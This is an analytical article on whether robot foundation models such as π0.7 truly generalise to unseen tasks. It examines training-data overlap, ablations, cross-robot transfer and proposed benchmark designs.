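Other tests used tasks for which the company had deliberately collected no robot data, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping headphones. Ai and colleagues reported that success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot.

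A statement that no data was collected for a task is a weaker guarantee that the task is new to the robot than a held-out list. Physical Intelligence's announcement of its model, *π0.7* (2026), describes how the company traced the robot's ability to put a sweet potato in an air fryer. After a long search, it found two of its own recordings in which a robot handled an air fryer, one of them labelled "push the frying basket into the airfryer". DROID, an open dataset from a different robot, also contained some related material.

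Loading the air fryer has four scored steps: open the fryer, pick up the potato, put it in and close the fryer. The recordings show a robot closing an air fryer, so at least one step was not entirely new, although the full sequence may have been.

The robot also needed help with the sequence of steps. When told only to load the potato, it completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person gave it one step at a time. Coaching tests whether the robot can follow familiar kinds of instruction with an unfamiliar appliance, but the person works out how to combine the steps.

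The researchers used the coaching sessions to train a model that gives the steps automatically, and the robot performed roughly as well without the human coach. No one had to steer the arm for this extra training. But the sequence of steps was no longer new to the system, so the later success is evidence that it can be taught efficiently, not that it can recombine what it knows without examples.

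To find out whether varied data caused the success on new tasks, Ai and colleagues trained two more versions, one without the most varied 20% of the robot data and one without a random 20%. The first did much worse than the second on new short tasks.

One explanation is that a policy learns to recombine skills from varied data. Another is that the most varied fifth contained most of the recordings that resembled the test tasks. Removing only those close matches would help to distinguish between these explanations.

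### An old task on a different robot

π0.7 was also tested on folding shirts with a pair of large industrial arms called UR5e. The company had recorded these arms doing other tasks and a much smaller two-armed robot folding laundry, but it had no recordings of the UR5e arms folding laundry. Datasets normally record which robot was used in each episode, so researchers can check for this pairing more easily than they can search for everything that resembles an air fryer.

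π0.7 folded shirts on the large arms in 80% of trials, with generated pictures as guidance. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6% of 30 trials. People steering the small robot often tilted its gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 used a vertical grasp on the large arms. It was therefore not simply replaying the movement from the demonstrations.

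This is good evidence that the model can transfer a skill to another robot body. But each trial involved one shirt and one familiar task, so the results barely test whether the model matches words to the right objects.

### Other claims from 2026

Google DeepMind makes similarly broad claims but gives less detail about novelty. *Gemini Robotics 2* states that the model can complete tasks it has not been trained on. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, credits a separate reasoning model with helping robots generalise to "novel situations and goals", but doesn't explain how the team established that these were novel.

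Google DeepMind (2026) also evaluated a smaller version on tasks outside the training distribution. Its most specific figures are for adapting to new robots. On one robot, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% as the hours of data per task increased, while the previous version reached only 6.7%. These figures measure how quickly the model learns from new examples, whereas a test of recombination would withhold examples of the tested combination.

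*Riemann-1.0* (2026) defines novelty more narrowly. Its robot receives instructions held out of the final training stage, such as "Put the red cube on the yellow plate", but the kinds of object are familiar. One instruction chains three such placements. This is close to a classic test of held-out combinations, except that earlier training stages may have contained something similar.

A modular system can avoid much of this uncertainty. In *Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse* (2026), a language model breaks the task into steps once, and ready-made skills for perception, motion planning and control carry them out. The robot sorted objects with 93.0% success per object, poured water in 80.0% of trials, inserted a plug in 83.3% and flipped packages in 76.7%. The system had no demonstrations of these tasks, so it can't have memorised movements from them. But its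 designers built in the ability to combine skills, as with the logic program that solved gSCAN, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary policy learns this ability from data.

### New relative to which data?

*Same Scene, Different Task* counts a combination as new if it is missing from the demonstrations used to adapt the model to its robot. A pretrained model may still have seen the combination in other training data, such as another robot's recordings or material from the web. A claim that a pairing is "unseen" should therefore name the dataset it is missing from.

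These sources also provide different information. A photograph of a sweet potato in an air fryer shows what the result should look like, and a caption can supply the words for it, but neither contains the arm movements needed to produce it. A robot that succeeds after seeing only the photograph had to get those movements from elsewhere, while a robot that had seen another robot do the same task might only have had to adapt them.

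SmolVLA never succeeded on the pairings that Emukpere and colleagues held out. Pairings that leak into pretraining data can inflate a model's success rate, but they don't explain this failure. If SmolVLA's pretraining had included some of the held-out pairings, the result would reflect even worse on the model.

Critics of robot benchmarks argue that a success rate can't verify physical reasoning. A robot may succeed because it matched the instruction to a skill it already had, because the test resembled its training data, or because it worked out a suitable movement for a new situation, and the benchmark scores all three the same. The critics add that people tend to apply a generous interpretation of earlier scores to each new system without having tested that interpretation.

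They propose varying meaning and physical demands separately. A tester could describe the same air fryer in unfamiliar words, then go back to the familiar words but use an air fryer whose basket opens differently. If success falls only when the wording changes, the problem lies in the instruction. If it falls only when the basket changes, the robot probably can't adapt its movement. The test doesn't require access to the model's weights, but the tester needs some knowledge of which words and baskets were familiar.

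Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say definitively which tasks are unseen, because their dataset is too large, and that the model may be "remixing" skills from other situations. They argue that remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation, and that the practical benefit is similar either way because users don't need to collect new demonstrations.

That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants a robot to cook a potato, but it is less helpful for predicting what the robot will do next. A robot that relies on a few closely related recordings will probably fail with appliances that have no such recordings, while one that recombines skills more freely should cope with many of those appliances.

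Gao and colleagues' fork study shows how to measure part of this difference. Their policy trained on earlier robot data and new demonstrations without variation succeeded on 22 of 90 pairings, which gives a baseline for what pretraining contributed. The policy trained on varied demonstrations succeeded on 59, and the researchers could attribute the increase to the 16 combinations they had chosen.
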